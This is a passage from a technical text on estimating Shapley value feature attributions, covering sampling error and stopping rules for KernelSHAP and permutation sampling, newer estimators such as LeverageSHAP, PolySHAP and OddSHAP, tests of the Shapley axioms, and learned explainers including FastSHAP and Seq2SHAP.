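$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) = \frac{4H^2}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[(Z_i - Z_j)\,v(Z)\right].$$

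A program can estimate the right-hand side from the values it has already computed. Only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features have a non-zero term.

The original KernelSHAP has no such exact formula. Covert and Lee suggest splitting the $n$ draws into batches of size $n_0$, fitting each batch separately and scaling down the covariance of the batch estimates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_n) \approx \frac{n_0}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_{n_0}).$$

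This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws. They could not prove this, but in their tests the variance multiplied by $n$ stayed constant. Each batch has to be large enough to give a unique solution. With ten batches, the standard error is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

Another option is to use the large-sample variance formula from the section on regression, with the fitted regression's residuals in place of the exact misfits $r(S)$. This fails for small samples. For example, the estimate (0, 0, 0, 1) in that section fitted its sample perfectly, so its standard error would be zero.

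The same large-sample formula gives the number of draws needed to tell an essential feature from a dummy. In the running example, the true difference between the attributions of features 1 and 4 is 1/3, and its estimate from $n$ draws has a standard deviation of $1.17/\sqrt n$. That is 0.05 with 500 draws, which is small enough to make the difference clear, but about 0.24 with Captum's 23 random coalitions.

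### When to stop sampling

Covert and Lee propose to stop when the largest standard error is a small enough fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions:

$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) < t\,\left(\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i\right).$$

They suggest $t = 0.01$. Because the variance falls as $1/n$, the same quantities give a forecast of the total number of draws. If $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation for a single draw, then

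$$N \approx \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2.$$

In their tests the early forecasts tended to be too high, but they became more accurate as samples accumulated.

For permutation sampling in the running example, $\sigma$ is 0.47 and the gap is 1/3, so the rule with $t = 0.01$ takes about 20,000 orders, or 100,000 evaluations at five per order. KernelSHAP takes about 65,000 evaluations, or 13,000 with complements. These are far more evaluations than a game with 16 coalitions needs, but a large game with similar variation would need as many draws. Setting $t$ to 0.05 divides all these counts by 25.

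The choice of estimator can matter even more than the threshold. To reach the same mean squared error on the census data, Covert and Lee's unbiased version of Kernel SHAP needed 381 times as many samples as the original did when it sampled coalitions together with their complements. On the German credit data, it needed more than 17,000 times as many.

The rule does not guarantee a correct ranking. The standard error of a difference is at most twice the largest single standard error, so with $t = 0.01$, two features whose values differ by more than about 4% of the gap can be told apart at the 95% level, but closer ones may not be. If all the features are interchangeable, the true gap is zero and the program may never meet the condition, so it also needs a maximum number of draws.

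### Error from a small background set

These standard errors measure only the error from sampling coalitions. If $v(S)$ averages over $B$ background rows, those rows are usually a sample too, and another sample would give a different game. Evaluating more coalitions does not reduce the error from sampling the rows.

Each attribution averages the Shapley values computed against the $B$ individual background rows. If the rows are independent draws, the standard error due to the choice of rows is the standard deviation of those $B$ values divided by $\sqrt B$.

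Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 in the running example each have a reference value of "yes" or "no" with equal probability. For one row, the essential features whose reference value is "no" share the credit equally, and the others get nothing. Feature 1's attribution averages 0.29 over all possible rows, with a standard deviation of 0.34. With 100 rows, the background standard error is 0.034, even if the program evaluates all 16 coalitions and reports zero sampling error.

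That exact calculation takes 1,600 model runs, which would also cover 320 random orders, each with a newly drawn row. The spread of the contributions across those orders includes both kinds of error and gives a standard error of 0.025. Using many rows once each is therefore more accurate here than using a few rows exhaustively, although the attributions then sum to the correct total only for the rows drawn.

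Covert and Lee apply the same idea to regression by pairing each sampled coalition with its own randomly drawn data row. They still compute the values of the empty and full coalitions as averages over the data, so the attributions still sum to the required total. They tested this on two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole data set. The versions that averaged over the data for every coalition were too slow to run to convergence, and only the single-row versions with complements reached the threshold on both data sets.

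Background error arises only when the background rows stand for a larger population. If a lender wants to compare an applicant with 100 particular customers, those customers define the game and there is no background error. When the rows do stand for a larger population, one way to measure the full error is to split them into several groups, estimate the attributions for each group with new coalitions, and compare the results.

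### Reusing every evaluation

Newer estimators are designed to reduce sampling error without more evaluations. SVARM (Kolpaczki et al., AAAI 2024) uses the fact that a Shapley value is the difference between two averages, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that do not. Unlike permutation sampling, SVARM estimates the two averages separately, so each sampled coalition updates one of them for every feature.

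SVARM's two averages come from unrelated coalitions, so their difference has a high variance. A dummy feature no longer gets exactly zero, and the attributions no longer add up to exactly the right total. According to Olsen and Jullum, SVARM performed about as well as or worse than KernelSHAP without complements in Kolpaczki and colleagues' own simulations.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces LeverageSHAP, which keeps KernelSHAP's regression but changes how often it draws coalitions of each size. It draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a regression's fit at one data point depends on that point's own value. A coalition with $s$ of the $d$ features has a leverage score of $1/\binom ds$, so every size from 1 to $d-1$ is equally likely. With 20 features, about 11% of the draws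 have one or 19 features, compared with 30% for KernelSHAP. The regression reweights the draws to compensate, so it converges to the same answer.

Musco and Witter prove a guarantee for finite samples. The number of evaluations has to be proportional to $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\epsilon\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

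Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of what the exact additive fit leaves unexplained to what it explains, not counting the equal share of the total that every feature gets. It is 0 for a game without interactions and 10 in the running example. When $\gamma = 10$, a relative squared error of 1% requires $\epsilon = 0.001$.

The tests of LeverageSHAP used tree models for eight data sets, with ten evaluations per feature. On a crime data set with 101 features, the median relative squared error was 0.088 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.016 for SHAP's optimised version and 0.009 for LeverageSHAP. Much of this gain comes from pairing, which alone reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more. LeverageSHAP was also at least as accurate as the alternatives when the values of $v$ had low or moderate noise, as they do with a small background sample.

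LeverageSHAP has the same guarantees for the three properties as KernelSHAP with random coalitions. In the running example, with 500 unpaired draws, it lowers the standard deviation of the dummy's attribution only from 0.028 to 0.026.

Olsen and Jullum also change this regression, using fixed weights. They report that their best version needs 5% to 50% fewer evaluations than SHAP's KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

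### Finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved the first finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. They rewrote the constrained regression as an unconstrained one with orthogonal columns, so the exact solution is a matrix multiplied by the vector of coalition values. An estimator can either solve the regression on a sample of coalitions, as KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP do, or approximate the multiplication directly, as unbiased KernelSHAP does.

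For regression estimators, they prove that an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ takes a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{\Gamma}{\delta\,\epsilon^2} + \eta\,\log\frac d\delta.$$

The first term controls the accuracy, and $\Gamma$ depends on the part of the game that an additive fit misses. The second term keeps the sampled regression stable, with $\eta$ proportional to $d$ for LeverageSHAP and $d\log d$ for KernelSHAP. The bound for direct multiplication has only the first term, but its $\Gamma$ depends on the whole game. This fits Covert and Lee's finding that the unbiased version is much noisier.

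KernelSHAP's bound can be larger than LeverageSHAP's by at most a logarithmic factor, and for some games it is smaller by a factor of about $d/\log d$. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also propose drawing coalitions using the geometric mean of the two methods' probabilities, and construct a game in which this clearly beats both. On eight tabular data sets, the three performed similarly, with LeverageSHAP's probabilities slightly ahead.

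Their experiments also favour modifying unbiased KernelSHAP by subtracting an equal share of the total for each feature present before averaging, then adding it back to the attributions. This adds little computation, and in the running example with 500 draws it reduces the standard deviation of the dummy's attribution from 0.035 to 0.028. But the attributions of features 1 and 2, which had been equal in every run, now differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.065.

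Users cannot calculate a budget from these bounds, because $\Gamma$ depends on the values of all the coalitions. The bounds also overstate the number of draws needed to make failures rare. Reducing $\delta$ from 10% to 1% multiplies the first term by ten, whereas the normal approximation for a single attribution requires only about 2.5 times as many draws. The bounds prove that the number of evaluations need not grow exponentially with $d$, but standard errors are more useful for a particular explanation.

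### Correcting a fitted model

Since the error of a regression estimator depends on what its additive model misses, a more flexible model should help. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit an approximation $f$ to the sampled coalition values and use additivity to split the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f).$$

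They choose a kind of model for which $\phi_i(f)$ is easy to compute exactly, such as an ensemble of decision trees. They then estimate $\phi_i(v-f)$ by a weighted average of the errors $v(S) - f(S)$ over sampled coalitions. If the trees fit well, these errors are small and so is the variance of the estimate.

Correcting a model on the same coalitions that trained it introduces bias, because a flexible model fits those coalitions too closely. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, train a model on nine, correct it on the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part. This procedure, called cross-fitting, makes the estimate unbiased. They also prove that a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to keep the estimate's squared error to at most a chosen fraction of a weighted sum of the model's squared errors. Skipping cross-fitting typically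 made the error 1.8 times as large with trees, but made the method run 2.6 to 9.9 times faster. With a linear model, skipping it gives exactly LeverageSHAP.

In the correction, a coalition's error adds to its members' attributions and subtracts from those of the other features. These amounts cancel unless the coalition is empty or full, so the attributions have the right total in every run if the program corrects those two coalitions exactly. Symmetry and the dummy property hold only on average. In a single run, a dummy feature's correction term is usually not exactly zero, even if the trees never use that feature.

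With 40 evaluations per feature, the mean error over eight data sets was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. For data sets with at least 30 features, Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which favors tree-based approximations. For smaller data sets they explained neural networks, and the error was 31 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on the census data but about 50% higher on real-estate prices. With few evaluations, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

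### Fitting the interactions

PolySHAP adds coefficients for chosen interactions to the regression, and its estimates converge to the exact Shapley values whichever interactions the user includes. When all coalitions are evaluated, fitting the game with interactions and then taking the Shapley values of the fit gives the same answer as fitting an additive model directly. Both are projections, and projecting first onto a larger space does not change the final result.

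The difference appears with a partial sample. If we evaluate only the empty coalition, the full coalition and the four single features in the running example, KernelSHAP returns 1/4 for every feature. If we add a coefficient for the interaction among features 1, 2 and 3, the regression sets it to 1, and dividing this equally among the three features gives the exact answer, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). If we add a coefficient for features 1, 2 and 4 instead, we get the wrong answer, (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). Both regressions with an interaction fit all six values perfectly, so we cannot detect the mistake from the quality of the fit.

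A richer model reduces the noise that leaks into dummies' attributions, but as in KernelSHAP, any coalition that the model does not match exactly can still add noise to every attribution, including a dummy's. A model that removes 90% of the mean squared misfit reduces the dummy's standard error by a factor of about three. The leakage disappears only if the model can represent the game exactly and the sample is large enough to determine its coefficients.

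*PolySHAP* tests the method on 15 games. Pairing already provides the benefit of two-way interactions, so the gains over paired KernelSHAP come from three-way interactions. Including all of these gave the best results on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small fraction of these interactions, and the improvements were modest.

### Fitting only the odd part

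As the section on regression explained, the even part of a game does not affect its Shapley values, so coefficients spent on it are wasted. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this with OddSHAP. They write the game as a sum of functions of the form $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, one for each group of features $T$. Each function equals 1 or −1 depending on whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of the features in $T$. The function belongs to the odd part of the game if $T$ has an odd number of features, and to the even part otherwise. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of the function for $T$, the Shapley values are

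$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

In the running example, the coefficients for $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ are all $-1/8$. Feature 1 therefore gets $2\,(1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3$. The method does not need to estimate the game's three pairwise terms.

OddSHAP first fits decision trees to paired samples to find the odd groups with the largest coefficients. It then regresses on those groups and the single features, using about ten evaluations per coefficient. The regression enforces the correct total, and the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample approaches all coalitions. OddSHAP does not guarantee symmetry or the dummy property before then, because the trees may select a group containing one feature and miss the matching group containing an interchangeable feature. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley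 values of the fitted trees, whose total may not match the model's.

The table shows mean squared errors from Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark, divided by LeverageSHAP's error on the same task. Each method had about 100 evaluations per feature. The first two games come from DistilBERT and a vision transformer, the pre-2025 networks described earlier. The others come from tree models.

| Method | DistilBERT (14 features) | Vision transformer (16) | Real estate (15) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
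|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| SVARM | 4.8 | 1.6 | 97 | 65 | 20 |
| LeverageSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP, order three | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Regression adjustment with trees | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

PolySHAP reduces the error a thousandfold on the real-estate model but does not help with either network. A likely reason is that the networks have more high-order interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes no interactions of order five or higher. It did very well on most tree models but was less accurate than permutation sampling on DistilBERT. Their estimates confirmed that these interactions are largely negligible in the tree models but substantial in the networks. Results on tree models are therefore a poor guide to how well these methods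 explain a neural network.

### Statistical efficiency is not the efficiency axiom

A May 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues has "first-order efficiency" in its title. "Efficiency" here has its statistical meaning of a small error for a given number of samples, and doesn't imply that the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. "First-order" refers to the part of the mean squared error proportional to $1/m$, which dominates in large samples.

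Liu and colleagues show that the leading error of many estimators has the same form, an average of weighted differences $v(S) - h(S)$, where $h$ is an approximation to the game. This $h$ is zero for unbiased KernelSHAP, the best additive fit for the original KernelSHAP, and the fitted model for regression adjustment. An estimator's accuracy therefore depends on how it draws coalitions and how well $h$ matches the game. Liu and colleagues propose EASE, which uses a pilot sample to choose the sampling scheme and $h$ together, and report lower errors than existing estimators at the same budget. EASE's criterion measures only squared error, so users who need the attributions to sum exactly to the total need to check that separately.

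This result also gives an approximate standard error, which is the standard deviation of those weighted differences divided by $\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the leading error dominates once the number of draws is of order $d\log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP and $d\log^2 d$ for LeverageSHAP. The constants are unknown, so comparing several independent runs is safer with small samples.

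### Choosing an estimator

For up to about 12 features, evaluating every coalition is usually the best choice, since 12 features have only 4,096 coalitions. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property then hold in every run, and the only remaining error comes from the background sample. If each evaluation is very slow, as when it requires retraining a model, even ten features may be too many.

With more features, the choice of estimator depends first on what the attributions are for. Permutation sampling with reversed orders is still the safest method for checking zeros and the totals of separate groups, because none of the newer estimators gives dummies exactly zero in every run. KernelSHAP on complete layers guarantees equal attributions for interchangeable features, though it can give dummies large attributions.

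The best estimator for the sizes of the main attributions depends mostly on the number of evaluations available per feature. With ten or fewer, LeverageSHAP with complements is a good default because there is too little data to fit interactions. With around 100, OddSHAP or regression adjustment with trees is usually more accurate. PolySHAP suits games with up to about 30 features and mostly low-order interactions.

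With hundreds of features or more, fitting time also matters. OddSHAP's fitting time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations unless the user limits the number of interactions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that for images with 3,072 features, regression was more accurate than direct multiplication for the same number of samples but took longer. Grouping the features is often more practical if the user wants attributions for the groups.

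## Testing an attribution for the three properties

Strictly speaking, symmetry fails if the attributions of two interchangeable features differ even in the tenth decimal place. A useful test must therefore specify how large a violation matters and how often a run may exceed that size. The estimator must also be able to fail the test, which rules out some obvious checks.

### Axioms with a tolerance

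*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the axioms for this purpose. Its main application is pricing data, where the players are training examples and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in $S$. Sampling can give two identical examples different values, and therefore different prices. The relaxed axioms also work when the players are features.

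A relative tolerance $\epsilon_1$ and an absolute tolerance $\epsilon_2$ give each feature a margin of $t_i = \epsilon_1|\phi_i| + \epsilon_2$. The estimates $\hat\phi_i$ then have to meet three conditions:

- Nullity: if $\phi_i = 0$, then $|\hat\phi_i| \le \epsilon_2$.
- Symmetry: if $\phi_i = \phi_j$, then $|\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j| \le t_i + t_j$.
- Desirability: if feature $i$ adds at least as much as feature $j$ to every coalition, and more to at least one, then $\hat\phi_i$ falls short of $\hat\phi_j$ by less than $t_i + t_j$.

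The estimates are $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \delta)$-Shapley fair if all three conditions hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one fails. The first two conditions are defined in terms of the true Shapley values, so they cover more cases than the axioms. For example, a feature whose contributions cancel has a Shapley value of zero without being a dummy, and nullity still requires its estimate to be close to zero.

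Zhou and colleagues leave out efficiency because they consider it difficult to verify in machine learning and see no sense in distributing a total among features. The first reason does not apply to the games considered here, because computing the required total $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ takes only two evaluations. The second is an objection to requiring efficiency at all. Zhou and colleagues also leave out linearity, since they consider only one game at a time.

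### The fidelity score and its bound

To connect the tolerances to a sampling budget, Zhou and colleagues define a fidelity score for each estimate:

$$f_i = \frac{\left(|\phi_i| + \epsilon_2/\epsilon_1\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}.$$

With no absolute tolerance, this is the signal-to-noise ratio that engineers use. For $n$ features whose lowest score is $f$, unbiased estimates are Shapley fair with

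$$\delta = \frac{n}{\epsilon_1^2 f}.$$

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which any random quantity lies more than $t$ from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by $t^2$. Setting $t$ to the margin $t_i$ gives a failure probability of at most $1/(\epsilon_1^2 f_i)$ for feature $i$. Summing these over all $n$ features gives the bound. If every estimate is within its margin, the error in a difference between two estimates is at most the sum of their margins, so all three conditions hold.

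In the running example, suppose we want $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with a negligible absolute tolerance. After $m$ random orders, the estimates for features 1, 2 and 3 each have variance $2/(9m)$. Each has a true value of 1/3, so its fidelity score is $m/2$. Feature 4 always gets exactly zero, so it does not affect the lowest score. The bound then gives $\delta = 4/(0.01 \times m/2) = 800/m$, so reaching $\delta = 0.05$ takes 16,000 orders.

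Chebyshev's inequality gives far more orders than necessary. By a normal approximation, about 1,100 orders keep all three errors within their margins of 1/30 in 95% of runs, but the bound guarantees only that the failure probability for 1,100 orders is at most 73%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution. The three conditions are also weaker than the margins used in the proof. Only symmetry can fail in this example, and keeping the three differences within 1/15 takes about 820 orders.

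The absolute tolerance matters much more for KernelSHAP, because its estimates for dummies are noisy. A dummy's score is $(\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1)^2$ divided by the variance of its estimate. In the running example, that variance is $0.625$ divided by the number of draws for the unbiased version. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ and an absolute tolerance of $\epsilon_2 = 0.01$, the bound requires 500,000 draws. Zhou and colleagues set $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$ to 0.001 in their experiments, which here gives an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 and requires five billion draws. A more sensible absolute tolerance is the smallest attribution that would affect a decision.

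### What happened to duplicates

Since the lowest score determines the bound, Zhou and colleagues propose an estimator that always uses its next evaluation on the player with the lowest current score. It also learns which coalition sizes to sample more often. Like other adaptive samplers, it can undersample a player whose rare effects have not yet appeared.

To test symmetry, researchers in one study duplicated 50 training examples and estimated all 100 values with a budget of 2,000 evaluations after a short start-up phase. They then counted the pairs of identical examples whose values differed by more than the tolerance. On both a synthetic data set and a forest cover data set, their method left fewer such pairs than the five standard estimators they compared it with. The lowest fidelity scores of those estimators stayed close to zero even as the budget grew.

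In a second experiment, on training examples with almost no value, the total error was 0.014 for the best version of the adaptive method, 0.021 for separate random orders and 0.644 for KernelSHAP. A third experiment compared the methods' explanations of a random forest with seven features. KernelSHAP put an average of 1.8 of the 21 pairs of features in the wrong order, compared with 0.2 for separate random orders and none for the best adaptive versions.

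KernelSHAP's poor results need qualifying because Zhou and colleagues tested the unbiased version. They chose it on the grounds that Covert and Lee had shown the original to be less efficient, but Covert and Lee measured a much lower variance for the original. The seven-feature test is also artificial, because each method used 1,300 evaluations on a game with only 128 coalitions.

### Five tests

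According to *Beyond Additivity* (2025), the Shapley axioms are "not easily testable" and practitioners rarely validate them. One difficulty is that we usually don't know which features of a real model are dummies or interchangeable. We can get around this by adding features for which we know the right answer:

1. Compare the sum of the attributions with $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, evaluated separately.
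2. Add a feature that differs between the input and the background data but that the model never receives. Its attribution should be zero.
3. Replace one feature with two switches. The feature keeps its actual value only if both switches are on, and otherwise takes its reference value. The two switches should get equal attributions.
4. Repeat the estimate with new random seeds.
5. Estimate the same game with a different estimator.

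All the tests should use the same background rows, output scale and number of evaluations. The user should also turn off feature selection in SHAP's KernelExplainer, because adding a test feature to a ten-feature model would otherwise trigger the ten-feature limit.

The sum test doesn't measure the accuracy of KernelSHAP or of permutation sampling with shared orders, since both give the right total in every run. It can still catch mistakes in the setup. The sum will be wrong if, for example, the user compares log-odds attributions with a probability, if the attributions and the total they are checked against use different background rows, or if the model's output is random, as with most language models.

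A short wrapper function can test the dummy property by accepting an extra feature and discarding it before calling the model. The feature has to vary, because the SHAP software skips estimation for any feature that matches the background and assigns it zero. With conditional replacement, the feature must also be independent of the others, or a non-zero attribution could be correct.

Adding a feature that the model ignores shows how large an attribution a dummy among the original features could get by chance. It does not change the true Shapley values of the original features. The added feature is interchangeable with any such dummy, so a sampler that treats all features alike gives both the same distribution of attributions. In the running example, feature 4 can serve as the added feature. With 500 coalitions, KernelSHAP gives it an attribution with a standard deviation of 0.028, so an attribution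 of 0.05 for another feature would be weak evidence that the model uses that feature. With the 23 random coalitions that Captum draws by default, even 0.2 would be weak evidence.

Permutation sampling gives a feature that the model ignores an attribution of exactly zero, even from a single feature order. Passing this test therefore does not show that the sampler used enough orders. A non-zero result would point to a bug, such as changing the background row between the two model evaluations being subtracted.

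The third test works for permutation sampling because its estimates satisfy symmetry only on average. Splitting feature 1 of the running example into two switches creates a game in which four players have to be present, so each switch has a true value of 1/4. With 100 orders, or 600 evaluations, the difference between the two switches' estimates has a standard deviation of 0.071. For KernelSHAP with 600 coalitions, the standard deviation is 0.064. If the attributions of two real features differ by no more than this, their ranking is unreliable.

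The switches change the game, so their attributions are useful only for testing. In this example the two switches get 1/2 together, although the original feature had 1/3. They also interact with each other even if the original model has no interactions. In each order, the later switch then gets the feature's whole effect, so a single order fails the test on a model that it would otherwise explain exactly. Averaging an order with its reverse would pass. The best feature to split is one with a large attribution, because two switches for a feature with no effect will match trivially.

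Unless the estimator guarantees symmetry in every run, the switches' attributions will rarely match exactly. A difference of more than about three times its standard error suggests a bug or an unreliable standard error, while a smaller one is ordinary sampling noise.

Rerunning the estimator with new seeds shows how much the attributions vary from run to run, including variation not captured by the reported standard errors. But several runs can produce the same wrong value. If a feature affects the output in only one of every thousand orders, there is an 82% probability that two runs of 100 orders each will both give it zero. A deterministic estimator repeats the same error on every run.

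Comparing against a second estimator can reveal errors that rerunning the first with new seeds doesn't. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP combine the coalition values differently, so a mistake in the weights of one does not affect the other. This comparison could have exposed the incorrect kernel weights in the R package, which the package's other safeguards missed.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) used both estimators to measure how much networks trained on relational databases (collections of linked tables) rely on each column. The two estimators often agreed closely on the order of the columns and the spread of the scores. When two other attribution methods were included, agreement was high for networks that predicted numbers and lower for those that predicted categories.

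They also found that masking one feature at a time often gives similar results, and suggested it as a substitute that needs less computation. Similar results don't show that the method satisfies the axioms, because it can rank the features correctly and still violate efficiency.

The table shows which tests each estimator can fail when the code is correct and the game is fixed.

| Estimator | Sum | Ignored feature | Two switches | New seeds | Second estimator |
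|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling with shared orders | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate draws for each feature | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate draws, gap shared equally | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KernelSHAP with random coalitions | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KernelSHAP on complete layers | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Learned explainer | only without normalisation | after retraining | after retraining | only if retrained | yes |

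### Explainers that learn to predict Shapley values

The last row of the table refers to networks that take an input and return its attributions directly. After training, they need no sampled coalitions for a new input. FastSHAP, from 2021, trains such a network with KernelSHAP's regression. For each training input $x$, it draws coalitions from the Shapley kernel and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\right)^2\right],$$

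where $v_x$ is the game for input $x$ and $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the network's output for feature $i$. Training therefore needs no exact Shapley values. ViT-Shapley, which Covert, Kim and Lee published in 2022, applied the same idea to vision transformers.

*FastSHAP* proves that the network with the lowest possible training loss returns exact Shapley values for almost every input, provided that its outputs sum to the right total. The proof uses the theorem behind KernelSHAP, which shows that the Shapley values minimise the loss averaged over feature subsets for each input. It also assumes unlimited training data, a network flexible enough to represent the answer, and training that finds the global minimum. Real explainers don't meet these assumptions, so the proof does not guarantee that their attributions satisfy symmetry or the dummy property on any particular input.

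We can work out what a low loss does guarantee. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, show that on a fixed set of coalitions, the loss exceeds its minimum by a weighted squared distance from the regression's solution. With all coalitions included, the symmetry of the kernel makes this

$$\text{loss} - \text{minimum loss} = \frac{\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2}{2H}, \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{d-1},$$

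for attributions with the right total. A loss close to its minimum therefore means a small average error. But the minimum depends on the interactions in the game, and users don't know it. In the running example, the exact attributions have a loss of 0.227. Giving all four features 1/4, including the dummy, has a loss of 0.250. Someone who sees only a loss of 0.25 can't tell whether the explainer has learned anything about which features matter.

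Normalisation here means sharing any gap between the sum of the attributions and the required total equally among the features. As with sampled estimates, this guarantees efficiency but can give a dummy feature a non-zero attribution. *FastSHAP* used normalisation for tabular data, during both training and use, but not for images, so its image attributions may not add up to the required total.

On three of the tabular data sets in the FastSHAP paper, which had 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy, while permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. For small colour photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about two seconds, compared with 7.5 hours for KernelSHAP. FastSHAP took 11.5 hours to train, so it saved time overall only after about 1,500 images.

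FastSHAP also has a default game. It trains a second network to imitate conditional replacement, so a feature that the original model ignores can correctly get a non-zero attribution if it is correlated with one that the model uses. A test of the dummy property therefore has to use the same game as the explainer.

Other explainers are trained on attributions that a sampler computed in advance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one for text classifiers, which minimises the squared difference from sampled Shapley values. The best prediction under that loss is the average of the possible sampled values, so random noise cancels, but the explainer reproduces any systematic error in the sampler. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values computed on grids of several resolutions to train an explainer for neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as input.

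### Axiom checks on a vision-language model

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also introduce Seq2SHAP, a learned explainer for models that answer questions about images. They wanted to measure how much such a model relies on the question alone, for example when it calls a green banana yellow. The players are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image. The value of a coalition is how much closer it brings the model's answer to the answer the model would give without seeing the image.

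Seq2SHAP computes a score for each player from the model's internal activations for each token, then adds an equal share of any gap to each score. Its training targets are KernelSHAP estimates from 512 coalitions per example, half of them complements of the others. The loss compares the direction of the predicted and target attributions, separately for text and image, and the scale of a summary score calculated from them. An explanation takes two runs of the model and 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

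Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested three axioms on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, using 32 examples that Seq2SHAP had not trained on. The examples contained 802 players in all, about 25 each. For each example, they drew 32 coalitions, then measured how much the value changed when they added each missing player.

A player counted as a near-dummy if none of its measured contributions exceeded a threshold, set first at 5% of the total $|v(D) - v(\emptyset)|$ and then at 10%. Two players counted as near-exchangeable if their contributions differed by less than the threshold in every coalition measured for both, and there were at least four such coalitions. The reference was KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

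| Test | Threshold | Cases | KernelSHAP | Seq2SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: gap as a fraction of the total | – | 32 examples | 0.11 | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Dummy property: size of attribution | 5% | 5 players | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Dummy property: size of attribution | 10% | 22 players | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Symmetry: difference within a pair | 5% | 38 pairs | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Symmetry: difference within a pair | 10% | 239 pairs | 0.40 | 0.24 |

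The dummy and symmetry results are in standard deviations of the attributions within an example. For comparison, two players picked at random would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average if the attributions were normally distributed.

Seq2SHAP was bound to satisfy efficiency almost exactly, because normalisation forces its attributions to sum to the required total. KernelSHAP's gap of 0.11, which reached 0.51 in the worst example, is more surprising because its regression has the same constraint. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured the gap against a new evaluation of $v(D)$, so the value of the full coalition must have changed between the two calculations. The gap shows that the game was not exactly reproducible, and is not evidence of a flaw in KernelSHAP. The change also puts KernelSHAP at a disadvantage in the other tests, because its attributions were computed for a slightly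 different game from the one used to identify the near-dummies and the pairs.

The dummy results do not distinguish the two methods. At the 5% threshold, they are based on only five players. The threshold is also loose, because an equal share of the total among 25 players is only 4%. A near-dummy can therefore have a true attribution as large as the average player's, so a non-zero value is not necessarily an error. With about 16 measured contributions per player, the test could also miss rare effects.

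Seq2SHAP has a clearer advantage on symmetry, and the advantage remained among pairs with larger contributions (0.21 compared with 0.42). One likely reason is that sampling noise affects each player in a pair differently, while a network tends to give similar scores to tokens with similar activations. The network's attributions are therefore more consistent, but if it has learned the wrong score for such tokens, both attributions in a pair will be wrong in the same way.

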